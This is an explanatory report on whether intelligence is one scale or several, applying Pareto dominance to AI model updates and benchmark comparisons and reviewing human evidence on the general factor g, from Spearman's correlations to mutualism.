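# Multidimensional intelligence and what it means to improve an agent without loss on any dimension

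## Intelligence as one scale or several

Multidimensional intelligence is the idea that intelligence consists of several abilities, which a person, an animal or a machine can have in different amounts. The rival idea is that intelligence is a single quantity that some minds have more of than others. Psychologists have argued over the two since the early days of intelligence testing. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because people often forecast that a future system will be "more intelligent" than humans or than the system that designed it.

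Saying that one agent is more intelligent than another presupposes that the two can be ordered. Any two objects can be ordered by mass, since either one is heavier or they weigh the same, but it is much less clear that every pair of agents can be ordered by intelligence. A chess program can beat every human at chess and still be unable to cross a town. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the "linear model", the assumption that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes a related case, that intelligence is a space of competencies and not a threshold that a system either crosses or fails to cross. This case combines the claim that intelligence comes in degrees with the claim that it has several dimensions, and the first does not imply the second. Temperature,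 for example, comes in degrees but has only one dimension.

### Agents, environments and profiles

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions toward goals, such as a person, an animal or an AI system. An environment is a situation or task in which an agent acts and receives a score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a coin game as an example. The environment is a machine that tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent is a player who guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and the winnings are the score. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. With heavily biased coins, that strategy can do badly, and a player who keeps count of the results will notice and switch. Scores across the fair and biased versions of the game can therefore distinguish an agent that follows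 a fixed rule from one that learns.

A dimension is one respect in which agents are scored, and an agent's profile is its list of scores, one for each dimension. Here are three invented agents, scored out of ten on three abilities.

| Agent | Route-finding | Arithmetic | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A and B both beat C on all three abilities, so anyone who cares about these abilities at all will rank C last. But A finds routes better than B, and B calculates better than A. The two are incomparable, meaning that each is better than the other on some dimension. The table therefore ranks two of the three pairs, but it doesn't give a complete ranking, which places any two agents relative to each other, as a single scale does. To get one, someone has to bring in a rule from outside, such as how many points of arithmetic make up for one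 point of route-finding.

Sometimes one AI system scores at least as high as another on every ability, so it can't rank lower whichever abilities matter most. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, with ten points for each. (The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.) GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 points and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. GPT-5 scored higher on seven abilities, going from 4 to 10 on mathematics and from 0 to 7 on reasoning about novel problems. The models tied on the other three, at 0 for storing new long-term memories, 4 for retrieving stored memories and 3 for speed. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared a set of AI systems on eight dimensions.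 Their profiles had broadly the same shape, strong on language and factual memory and weak on planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects. They differed in overall level, which makes systems with similarly shaped profiles easy to rank however many dimensions there are.

Comparing two agents is harder when one of them is a person. Hendrycks and colleagues consider current AI systems narrower than well-educated people overall but far better on some specific tasks, so, as with A and B, each is ahead on something. Their scale cannot show this because it caps each ability at ten points. A model with ten points for mathematics might equal a proficient adult or be far beyond one. Only scores that continue above the human level can show that a person and a machine are incomparable.

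### A working definition

Legg and Hutter compared ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists to find what they shared. In all of them, an individual deals with something outside itself. Most involve success, and hence a goal. The emphasis on learning and adaptation implies situations that the individual could not fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as measuring "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and this report uses that as its working definition of what the scores should measure. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the definition has two parts, skill at particular tasks ("achieve goals") and generality ("a wide range of environments"), and that researchers often attend to only one.

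The definition leaves open whether intelligence is one thing or several. Legg and Hutter turn it into a single number by weighting simple environments more heavily than complex ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition but conclude that intelligence is "massively multidimensional", because there are very many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. Both pairs agree that measuring intelligence requires looking at many environments, but they disagree about whether there is a right way to add up the results.

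*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces the disagreement to two views of intelligence, realism and pluralism. Realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity, and take "X is more intelligent than Y" to mean that X comes closer to that capacity. Pluralists think that there are many capacities with no common measure, and the most extreme pluralists regard the sentence as a category error. Others take a position in between and say only that X is more intelligent than Y at a given task.

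Oldenburg and colleagues use desert ants as one test case. The ants find their way home over featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists say that ants and people both have approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists say that "path planning" is a label an outside observer has put on two different activities. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every creature counts as intelligent by the standard of its own niche, as pluralism suggests, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. On their account, even a universal capacity of the kind realists propose would not necessarily rank all systems on one scale, because different systems might be the best possible under different resource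 limits.

Comparing profiles assumes less than either view does. It requires only that both agents can be placed in the same environment and scored. An experimenter can test how well an ant and a person find their way back to a starting point in a desert, or give a person and an AI system the same mathematics test, without needing to know what process each one uses.

### Three things called a dimension

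Much confusion comes from using the word "dimension" for a single environment, a broad ability, and a common factor in statistics. A single environment might be one arithmetic test. A broad ability, such as quantitative knowledge or short-term memory, covers a family of related tasks. A common factor is a variable that a researcher infers from the correlations among many test scores.

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, used in human testing, can accommodate all of these. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it as the dominant framework for the structure of human abilities. The theory is a hierarchy with one general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom. A standard version, cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left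 out the physical and sensory abilities and arrived at their ten. The coevolution model then reduces those ten to two components and assigns vision and hearing to neither. Researchers can therefore count more than 80 dimensions of intelligence, or 16, ten, two or one, without disagreeing about any fact.

To see how the answers differ, suppose 200 pupils take twelve tests: four of arithmetic, four of vocabulary and four of mental rotation (judging how a shape would look when turned).

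- With each test as a dimension there are twelve, and plainly no single one will do, since some pupil who comes first on one test will not come first on another.
- Averaging within each group gives three broad abilities. They too are distinct if some pupils have strong arithmetic and weak vocabulary.
- Now suppose that pupils who do well in one group mostly do well in the others. A statistician may then find that one common factor accounts for most of the differences among the 200.

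Intelligence in this school is multidimensional in the first two senses and mostly not in the third. These answers are consistent, because a factor describes a tendency across all the pupils and allows for exceptions. Even when one factor accounts for most of the variation, Ann can be better than Ben at arithmetic and worse at mental rotation.

A statistical factor also depends on which agents are in the sample. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports an analysis by Krakauer of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. Through 2023 and early 2024, one component captured as much as 92% of the variation. Its share then fell to roughly 64% on the same benchmarks, as models that specialise in reasoning appeared. A count of factors therefore describes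 a population of agents together with a set of tests. Psychologists disagree about whether g in humans is also a real capacity inside each person.

### Speed, knowledge, resources and goals

People often confuse intelligence with four other things. Each can affect an agent's scores, so the working definition needs a rule for when each counts as part of intelligence.

Speed is the least obvious dimension. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines agents living in a simulated world. If the computer runs the whole simulation twice as fast, the agents behave exactly as before and notice nothing. If it speeds up only an agent, that agent can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions up to the limit its information allows. A player who already plays perfect tic-tac-toe gains nothing. On the working definition, then, speed counts only where the environment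 has its own clock, as in driving or timed chess. Designers of human tests have often treated speed as a separate ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues follow them, giving it a tenth of the total.

In 1921, a psychologist defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether this would make a library intelligent, and answer that knowledge counts when an agent can use it to achieve something. Chollet is stricter and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He considers skill alone poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. We can infer a general ability to learn from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer it from a chess program's skill. Psychologists make a similar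 distinction between crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the ability to handle new problems).

An adult does better than a young child at most tasks today, but the child may learn some new ones faster, so which of them is more intelligent depends on how much time they have to learn. The simplest treatment is to make current ability and the ability to learn separate dimensions, with one environment that scores the first attempt and another that scores performance after a period of practice. Child and adult may then be incomparable, which seems a fair description of them.

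Resources such as computing power or brain size do not count towards intelligence by themselves. Legg and Hutter remark that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation. Other definitions do take scarce resources into account, so anyone measuring intelligence needs to state which kind of definition they are using. Under either kind, the agent has to include whatever it uses during the test, so an AI model with a search engine and the same model without one are two agents with two profiles. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such aids mask weaknesses, for instance when search makes up for unreliable recall, or a very long input makes up for an inability to store new memories. This is a reason to test agents in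 more environments. A long input is not enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, so a profile that covers such tasks will include the low score.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the agent's goal by sending it a reward, a number for how well things are going, which the agent tries to maximize. They require a goal because without one nobody could observe the agent's intelligence. This method has a weakness known from animal research. An experimenter cannot explain the task to a rat, so a low score may mean that the rat could not solve the problem or that it never worked out what the problem was. A profile also records only how well an agent pursues the goals a tester sets, not what it would pursue if left to itself.

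### Why forecasts depend on the answer

The mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, far above humans in virtually all domains, both depend on some agents being "more intelligent" than others. If a complete ranking of intelligence exists, the human level is a point on it, and machine intelligence can be graphed over time. If none exists, then, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, intelligence cannot grow exponentially, although particular abilities and the speed of computers might. Whether people believe such a ranking exists also affects which dangers they look for. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists worry mainly about one superintelligent agent, and pluralists about separate harms in separate domains. Pluralism is not necessarily more reassuring,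 because a system far better than people at programming and far worse at folding laundry could still be dangerous, even though it would have no agreed place on a single scale.

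## What it means to improve without loss on any dimension

If there is no agreed way to add up an agent's scores, it makes sense to start with comparisons that don't require a total. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The same idea applies to the dimensions of a single agent, so an update to an AI system is a Pareto improvement if the system gets better on at least one dimension and worse on none.

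### Dominance in symbols

Suppose a tester scores agents X and Y on m dimensions, and a higher score is always better. (For cost or response time, where less is better, the tester can negate the measured value.) X's score on dimension i is xᵢ, and Y's is yᵢ.

| Relation | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| X dominates Y | xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one i | X is nowhere worse and somewhere better |
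| X strictly dominates Y | xᵢ > yᵢ for every i | X is better on every dimension |
| X and Y are incomparable | xᵢ > yᵢ for some i, and xⱼ < yⱼ for some other j | Each is better than the other somewhere |

A change is a Pareto improvement when the agent's new profile dominates its old one. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, define dominance the same way for choices with conflicting aims, such as buying a car that is both good and cheap. If two profiles differ, either one dominates the other or they are incomparable.

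In the table of invented agents above, A (8, 3, 6) strictly dominates C (3, 2, 5). GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, but not strictly, because the models tied on three. Shan, Ai and Ren use strict dominance to compare language models in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), reasoning that a user who cares only about a dimension on which two models tie has no reason to discard either. Ordinary dominance is better for judging improvement, because most updates leave something unchanged, and a model that already scores 100% on a test can't go higher.

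If version 2 of an agent dominates version 1, and version 3 dominates version 2, then version 3 dominates version 1. An agent that made only Pareto improvements could therefore never end up worse at anything than when it started. Incomparability doesn't carry over this way. The profile (3, 7) is incomparable with both (5, 5) and (4, 4), yet (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), so "incomparable" can't mean "about equally intelligent".

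### Order without units or weights

To check for dominance, a tester needs to know only which agent did better on each dimension, not by how much or whether a point of arithmetic is worth more than a point of conversation. The tester could stretch or squeeze any of the scales without changing any result, as long as higher scores stayed higher.

Rescaling the scores can change which agent has the higher average, even when it preserves their order on every dimension. Suppose two agents have profiles (100, 4) and (49, 36). Their averages are 52 and 42.5, so the first agent leads. If the tester replaces every score with its square root, the profiles become (10, 2) and (7, 6), with averages of 6 and 6.5, so the second agent leads. On both scales, each agent scores higher on one dimension, so neither is an improvement on the other without loss.

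Shan and colleagues use this property to compare language models. Their data come from "arenas", websites where people see two anonymous answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The usual statistical model gives each language model a hidden quality score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. Shan and colleagues prove that, on each dimension, ranking language models by their average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival gives the same order as ranking them by hidden score. They conclude that either measure identifies the same set of models that no other model strictly dominates, so the hidden scores don't need to be estimated. They applied their method to votes collected up to July 2025 on coding, mathematics and following instructions, and found three models that no other model strictly dominated.

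When a comparison uses only order, a tiny advantage counts as much as a huge one. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) discusses this problem for search algorithms used in *counterfactual generation*, which looks for small changes to an input that would alter a model's prediction. Its example is a choice among predictive models, where both error and size should be small. A very small model with a large error rate tends to survive repeated rounds of selection because no other model is smaller, even though no user would accept it. Similarly, a pocket calculator could be Pareto optimal among today's AI systems if the dimensions included multiplications per watt.

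Dominance also leaves many pairs unranked. Allmendinger and colleagues calculate how many under the simplest assumptions, that there are no ties and that each dimension is an independent coin toss between X and Y. X and Y each have a 1/2ᵐ chance of winning all m dimensions, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2/2ᵐ, which is one half for two dimensions and 1 in 512 for ten. In problems they generated by computer, fewer than 5% of the possible solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about half were with seven, and more than 99% were with twenty. Real abilities are not independent in this way, and dominance is more common when they correlate.

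*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball to dispute the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. This seems a complete answer to the claim that several dimensions make comparison meaningless, but it doesn't establish that any machine is or will be better than people on every dimension. One commenter pointed out that we know the component skills of a centre fielder, and asked whether we understand those of intelligence equally well.

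### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Two recent AI systems show how little it takes to prevent dominance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Both have scores on the benchmarks ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

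| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 30.16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |

The first row comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), both by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The second comes from the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Each system leads on one benchmark, so the two are incomparable, even for someone who cares much more about games than exams.

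The ARC-AGI-3 result looks reliable. ARC Prize only had time to test Opus 5 at its "high" reasoning setting, while Astra's 62.7% came from its "max" setting. But Astra still scored 54.8% at "high". The exam result is less certain because OpenAI doesn't describe the tools Opus 5 used, and different tools could explain some of the 6.4-point gap.

OpenAI's table has scores for Astra and Opus 5 on 20 capability benchmarks, not counting composite indices. Astra leads on 18. It trails on Humanity's Last Exam and, by a tenth of a point, on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 1.1 Main. If OpenAI had left out the exam, Astra would have missed dominance over Opus 5 on this list by only that tenth of a point. OpenAI chose the benchmarks, and Anthropic might have chosen different ones.

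### How the list of dimensions decides the verdict

Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows what happens when someone changes the list of dimensions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran both on three coding benchmarks and combined the results into an index.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 56 | 37 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62 | 54 |
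| DeepSWE | 68 | 72 |
| Coding Agent Index | 62 | 55 |

Adding a dimension can end one agent's dominance over another, but it can create dominance only between agents whose profiles were identical. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA alone, Astra dominates Sol. Sol leads on DeepSWE, so adding that benchmark makes the two incomparable. No fourth benchmark can reverse that, because Sol's lead on DeepSWE stays in the profile.

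Astra leads 62 to 55 on the index, which is close to a plain average of the three benchmarks. But if we treat each benchmark as a separate dimension, the two models are incomparable, because each beats the other on at least one. Splitting an average into its parts can't create dominance, because an agent that is nowhere worse on the parts and better on at least one must already have the higher average. This no longer holds if someone replaces a test with different ones, which can produce any result.

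**Merging dimensions.** If we average Terminal-Bench with DeepSWE and leave SWE-Atlas-QnA separate, Astra gets 62 on both dimensions, while Sol gets 54.5 and 54, so Astra dominates again. Sol is still four points better on DeepSWE, but the profile no longer shows it. Merging everything into one score would rank every pair of agents, but we would have to choose weights.

The pattern extends beyond coding. Artificial Analysis found that Astra gained about 90 Elo points over Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test built around office projects lasting several weeks. (Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons.) Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse, and Sol still led all models on presentation. On GDPval-AA v2, another test of professional work, Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol. So Astra is better than Sol on the company's composite scores, but it is not a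 Pareto improvement over Sol on the separate tests.

As criteria are added, more agents become Pareto optimal. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, mention choosing how to travel between two countries, where people want something fast, cheap and convenient. If only speed counts, the plane may be the one Pareto optimal choice. Once price counts too, a slow but cheap coach joins it, and a night train may join them once convenience counts. The plane stays Pareto optimal throughout. *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (2016) proves the general result by contradiction. If another option dominated the plane on the longer list of criteria, it would be at least as good as the plane on every old criterion. Unless the two had tied exactly on the old criteria, the plane could not have been Pareto optimal before.

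Anyone free to invent dimensions can therefore easily conclude that no agent dominates any other. For example, if agents are scored on both the number of arithmetic questions they get right and the number they get wrong, with higher counted as better on each, no two agents with different arithmetic scores will be comparable. Someone free to leave dimensions out can make one agent dominate another by dropping those on which it scores worse, so it is sensible to choose the dimensions, and give a reason for each, before looking at the scores. Even then, a finding of dominance applies only to those dimensions, and whether it could ever hold over every possible environment is a separate question.

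### What has to stay the same

Changing the test conditions can reverse a verdict as easily as changing the list. A language model takes a test inside a harness, the software that passes it observations and determines what it remembers from one step to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, far below Opus 5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then ran Sol in its own harness and claimed a higher score than Opus 5's. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning between steps and summarized old material instead of cutting it off.

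Astra's score varies just as much. Its 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer, Astra reached 99.9%. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% there, well above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, spread a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two numbers came from different harnesses. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, since both answer reasonable questions. Standard results show how models compare in identical conditions, while Provider Adapter results show how well each model does in the conditions its developer built for it, so a comparison has to use only one kind.

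Besides the harness, a fair comparison has to fix at least the following:

- **Time.** On a set of recent software vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns. OpenAI reports that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.
- **Cost.** Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index but cost about 60% more per task. If low cost is one of the dimensions, the two are incomparable. Astra tied with another model, Claude Fable 5.1, at $3.26 per task against $7.63, so on score and cost together Astra dominates it.
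- **Tools.** ARC Prize also tried Astra with a sandbox for running its own code. The people in its human study had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools combined.
- **Prompting.** On FrontierCode, where Astra trails Opus 5 by a tenth of a point, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code. A gap that small could easily depend on the wording.
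- **Practice.** In a robotics test, Artificial Analysis lets each model practise a task five times and keep its notes and code, then scores it in ten new scenes. A first-attempt score on the same task would measure something else.

Even careful testers can disagree about which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's table puts Astra ahead of Sol on DeepSWE, by 74.1% to 72.7%, whereas Artificial Analysis found Sol ahead by 72 to 68. Differences in benchmark version or set-up, or chance, could explain this.

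### Measurement error

With enough tests, chance alone will make almost any real improvement look like a mixture of gains and losses. Suppose an update raises a model's true success rate from 80% to 83% on each of 40 independent tests, which makes it a Pareto improvement. If each test has 100 questions, with new ones drawn for each version of the model, about 12 of the 40 scores will still fall.

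The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a success rate p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.0 percentage points for the old version and about 3.8 for the new one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates the standard error of the difference by the usual rule of squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root, which gives about 5.5 points here. The true gain of 3 points is 0.55 of that standard error, and a value drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution is at least that far below the mean about 29% of the time. We would therefore expect falls on about 12 of the 40 tests. Because scores come in whole questions, a more exact count is 10 or 11 falls and 2 or 3 ties. The chance that none of the 40 tests shows a fall is less than one in 100,000.

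Giving both versions the same questions helps, because a hard question then lowers both scores. Suppose that on a typical test the new version solves 8 questions that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one solved. The standard error of the difference drops to about 3.6 points, and the expected number of apparent falls drops from 12 to 8. Longer tests also help. A tester can choose the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate how many questions that requires, as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If the two versions get different questions, each needs about 2,600 per test for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages, which the software library *evalci* (2026) uses.

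Another approach is to count only the falls that are too large to blame on chance. But with 40 tests, if a tester flags every fall that chance would produce at most 2.5% of the time, a model that hasn't changed has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag. *evalci* offers Holm's correction for this, which sets a much stricter threshold for the most extreme result (0.05 divided by the number of comparisons) and relaxes it step by step for the rest.

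All of these methods depend on accurate standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A common cause is counting rewordings of one question as separate questions.

### No loss within a margin

Correcting for false alarms doesn't establish that a model has lost nothing. A short test will rarely detect a real loss, so a developer who wanted to report no significant falls could simply ask fewer questions. The burden of proof has to go the other way. The tester sets a tolerance margin εᵢ for each dimension before the test, and accepts an update only with good evidence that

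new scoreᵢ > old scoreᵢ − εᵢ for every dimension i.

Good evidence here means that the lower end of a confidence interval for the change lies above −εᵢ. To count as an improvement, the update also needs at least one dimension where the lower end is above zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies a related approach to changes in a model's dispositions, with bounds fixed in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to measure how much change the method finds when there is none.

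This standard is demanding. A measured rise from 80% to 83% on a 100-question test has a pessimistic estimate of about −6 points (3 minus 1.645 standard errors), so it can't rule out a loss of 5 points. If a model's true score stays at 80%, a test needs nearly 5,000 questions per version, again with separate questions for each, to have an 80% chance of confirming that the model has lost less than 2 points. An update with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests would have only a 13% chance of passing them all.

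Setting margins also requires a judgement about how much one unit matters on each test, which dominance by itself does not. For example, someone has to judge that two points matter little on a trivia test and a great deal on a test of drug doses.

A more serious problem is that small tolerated losses add up. Suppose the margin is 2 points and each update loses 1 point on one dimension and gains half a point on another. If the two dimensions swap roles with each update, both scores fall by half a point every two updates. After 40 updates, the model is 10 points worse on both. Each update passes when the tester compares it with the previous version, but the first version strictly dominates the last.

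Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software with two scores, the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each proposed update lowered one score by half the margin and raised the other by a quarter of the margin. The software deteriorated consistently under a policy that compared each update only with the most recently approved version. Policies that compared each update with every previously approved version limited the deterioration.

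Comparing each update with every earlier version means that no score can fall more than one margin below the best that any approved version achieved, apart from errors of measurement. It also makes updates harder to approve over time, because each one has to come close to the best past score on every dimension at once, even if no single earlier version did.

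## One general ability or many: evidence from human tests

How often one agent dominates another depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. With ten independent abilities, dominance is very rare, as the coin-toss calculation showed. If people who are good at one thing tend to be good at everything else, it should be much more common. Psychologists have measured these correlations in people for over a century, and they agree much more about the pattern than about its cause.

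### Spearman's correlations

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. For each person, let x be the distance from the average on one test and y the distance from the average on the other. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where Σ means adding up over everyone. Suppose four pupils score −3, −1, 1 and 3 relative to the average in arithmetic, and −1, −3, 3 and 1 in vocabulary. The products add up to 12 and each set of squares adds up to 20, so r is 12/20, or 0.6. The best pupil in arithmetic comes only second in vocabulary, but pupils above average on one test are above average on the other.

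In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman used this formula to compare very different abilities. At a village school, three people graded the children's intelligence, and Spearman tested how finely the children could tell apart pitches, shades and weights. All nine correlations between the gradings and the sensory tests were positive, and they averaged 0.38. At a preparatory school for boys, he compared exam results with musical ability, among other things. These are his correlations for four subjects.

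| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between mathematics and music. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes it as robust across sets of tests, populations and cultures. Spearman's own data could not have established that, because his preparatory school had only 33 pupils and the music figures cover only the 22 who took lessons. With 22 pupils, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8.

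### Extracting a common factor

Spearman explained the correlations between tests by proposing that every test draws on one general ability, now called g, and on something specific to that test. In modern notation, a pupil's standardized score on test i is λᵢg plus a specific part, where λᵢ is the test's loading, or its correlation with g. If the specific parts are independent of each other, two tests correlate only because of g, and the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢ × λⱼ.

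We can use this to work out the loadings from the table. Multiply the correlations of classics with English and with mathematics, then divide by the correlation between English and mathematics. Everything cancels except the square of the loading for classics:

(0.78 × 0.70) / 0.64 = 0.853

Classics has a loading of 0.924. Dividing its correlations with the other subjects by 0.924 gives loadings of 0.844 for English, 0.758 for mathematics and 0.682 for music. These calculations use four of the six correlations, so the other two can be used to check the model. It predicts 0.58 between English and music and 0.52 between mathematics and music. Spearman measured 0.51 for both, which is a good fit given so few pupils.

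Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that the factor accounts for. That share is 85% in classics, 47% in music, and 65% on average over the four subjects. These figures describe differences among these boys and don't mean that 65% of any boy's ability is general. Exceptions are also possible. Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

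Many researchers report the first principal component instead, as Krakauer did for AI models. Its share of the variance is usually a bit higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. It is 72% for this table, and Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as typical for human tests.

Beyond arguing that one factor fits, Spearman concluded that what his intelligence measures had in common was the same thing as what his sensory measures had in common. He argued that measurement error had lowered his correlations, and he corrected them by dividing by an estimate of each measure's reliability. The corrected correlation between the two common elements was about 1.00. But one of the corrected values he averaged was 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation. Such a sensitive correction, applied to data from a few dozen children, is weak evidence that the two are identical.

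### Rival explanations of the positive correlations

If Spearman was right, tests of dissimilar subjects should not correlate once we remove g. His data contained an exception for similar subjects. Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated at 0.66, and French prose and French dictation at 0.71, but the Latin tests correlated with the French ones at only 0.59 on average. He accepted that each pair shared something beyond g.

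In the 1930s, L. L. Thurstone argued that a single factor hides more informative ones. He proposed a set of primary mental abilities, such as verbal comprehension, number and spatial visualization. On this account, tests should form clusters, with high correlations inside each cluster and much lower ones between them. The clusters exist, but so do positive correlations between them, and Thurstone later allowed his primary abilities to correlate. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy, broad abilities account for the clusters, and g, above them, accounts for the correlations between clusters. The hierarchy describes the data better than either of the older theories, but it doesn't settle what g is.

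Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that g might not be an ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 elements, so they will correlate at about 0.5. More generally, if one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, they will correlate at about √p × √q. This is the same product rule that we used to extract g, with √p and √q as the loadings, so factor analysis of such tests would produce a strong common factor even though the mind has no general ability.

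Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, in which each ability grows partly by itself and partly with help from the others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how they adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In the simplest version, each ability settles at its own natural limit plus a fraction of the level of every other ability. With two abilities, a fraction of one quarter, and limits that vary equally and independently across people, the adult abilities correlate at 0.47.

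Mutualism predicts that people with a high level of one ability will later improve faster at another. Kievit and colleagues tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took part twice, about a year and a half apart. Their paper, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, reports that people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than g theory did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Simulations in that paper showed that data of this kind could have favoured a rival model. This evidence covers only two abilities, and neither study randomly assigned participants to learn more words, so something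 unmeasured, such as a home full of books, could raise vocabulary early and reasoning later.

Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences goes furthest towards separate abilities. He treats linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily and other talents as largely independent intelligences. If they are, tests of different intelligences should hardly correlate. That is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold that researchers have found across cultures and populations. In Spearman's small sample, music correlated at 0.51 with both English and mathematics. Some talents may still be fairly separate from the rest, since music had the lowest loading of the four subjects and most mental tests don't cover bodily skill. But verbal and mathematical ability, which people most often mean by intelligence, are clearly not independent.

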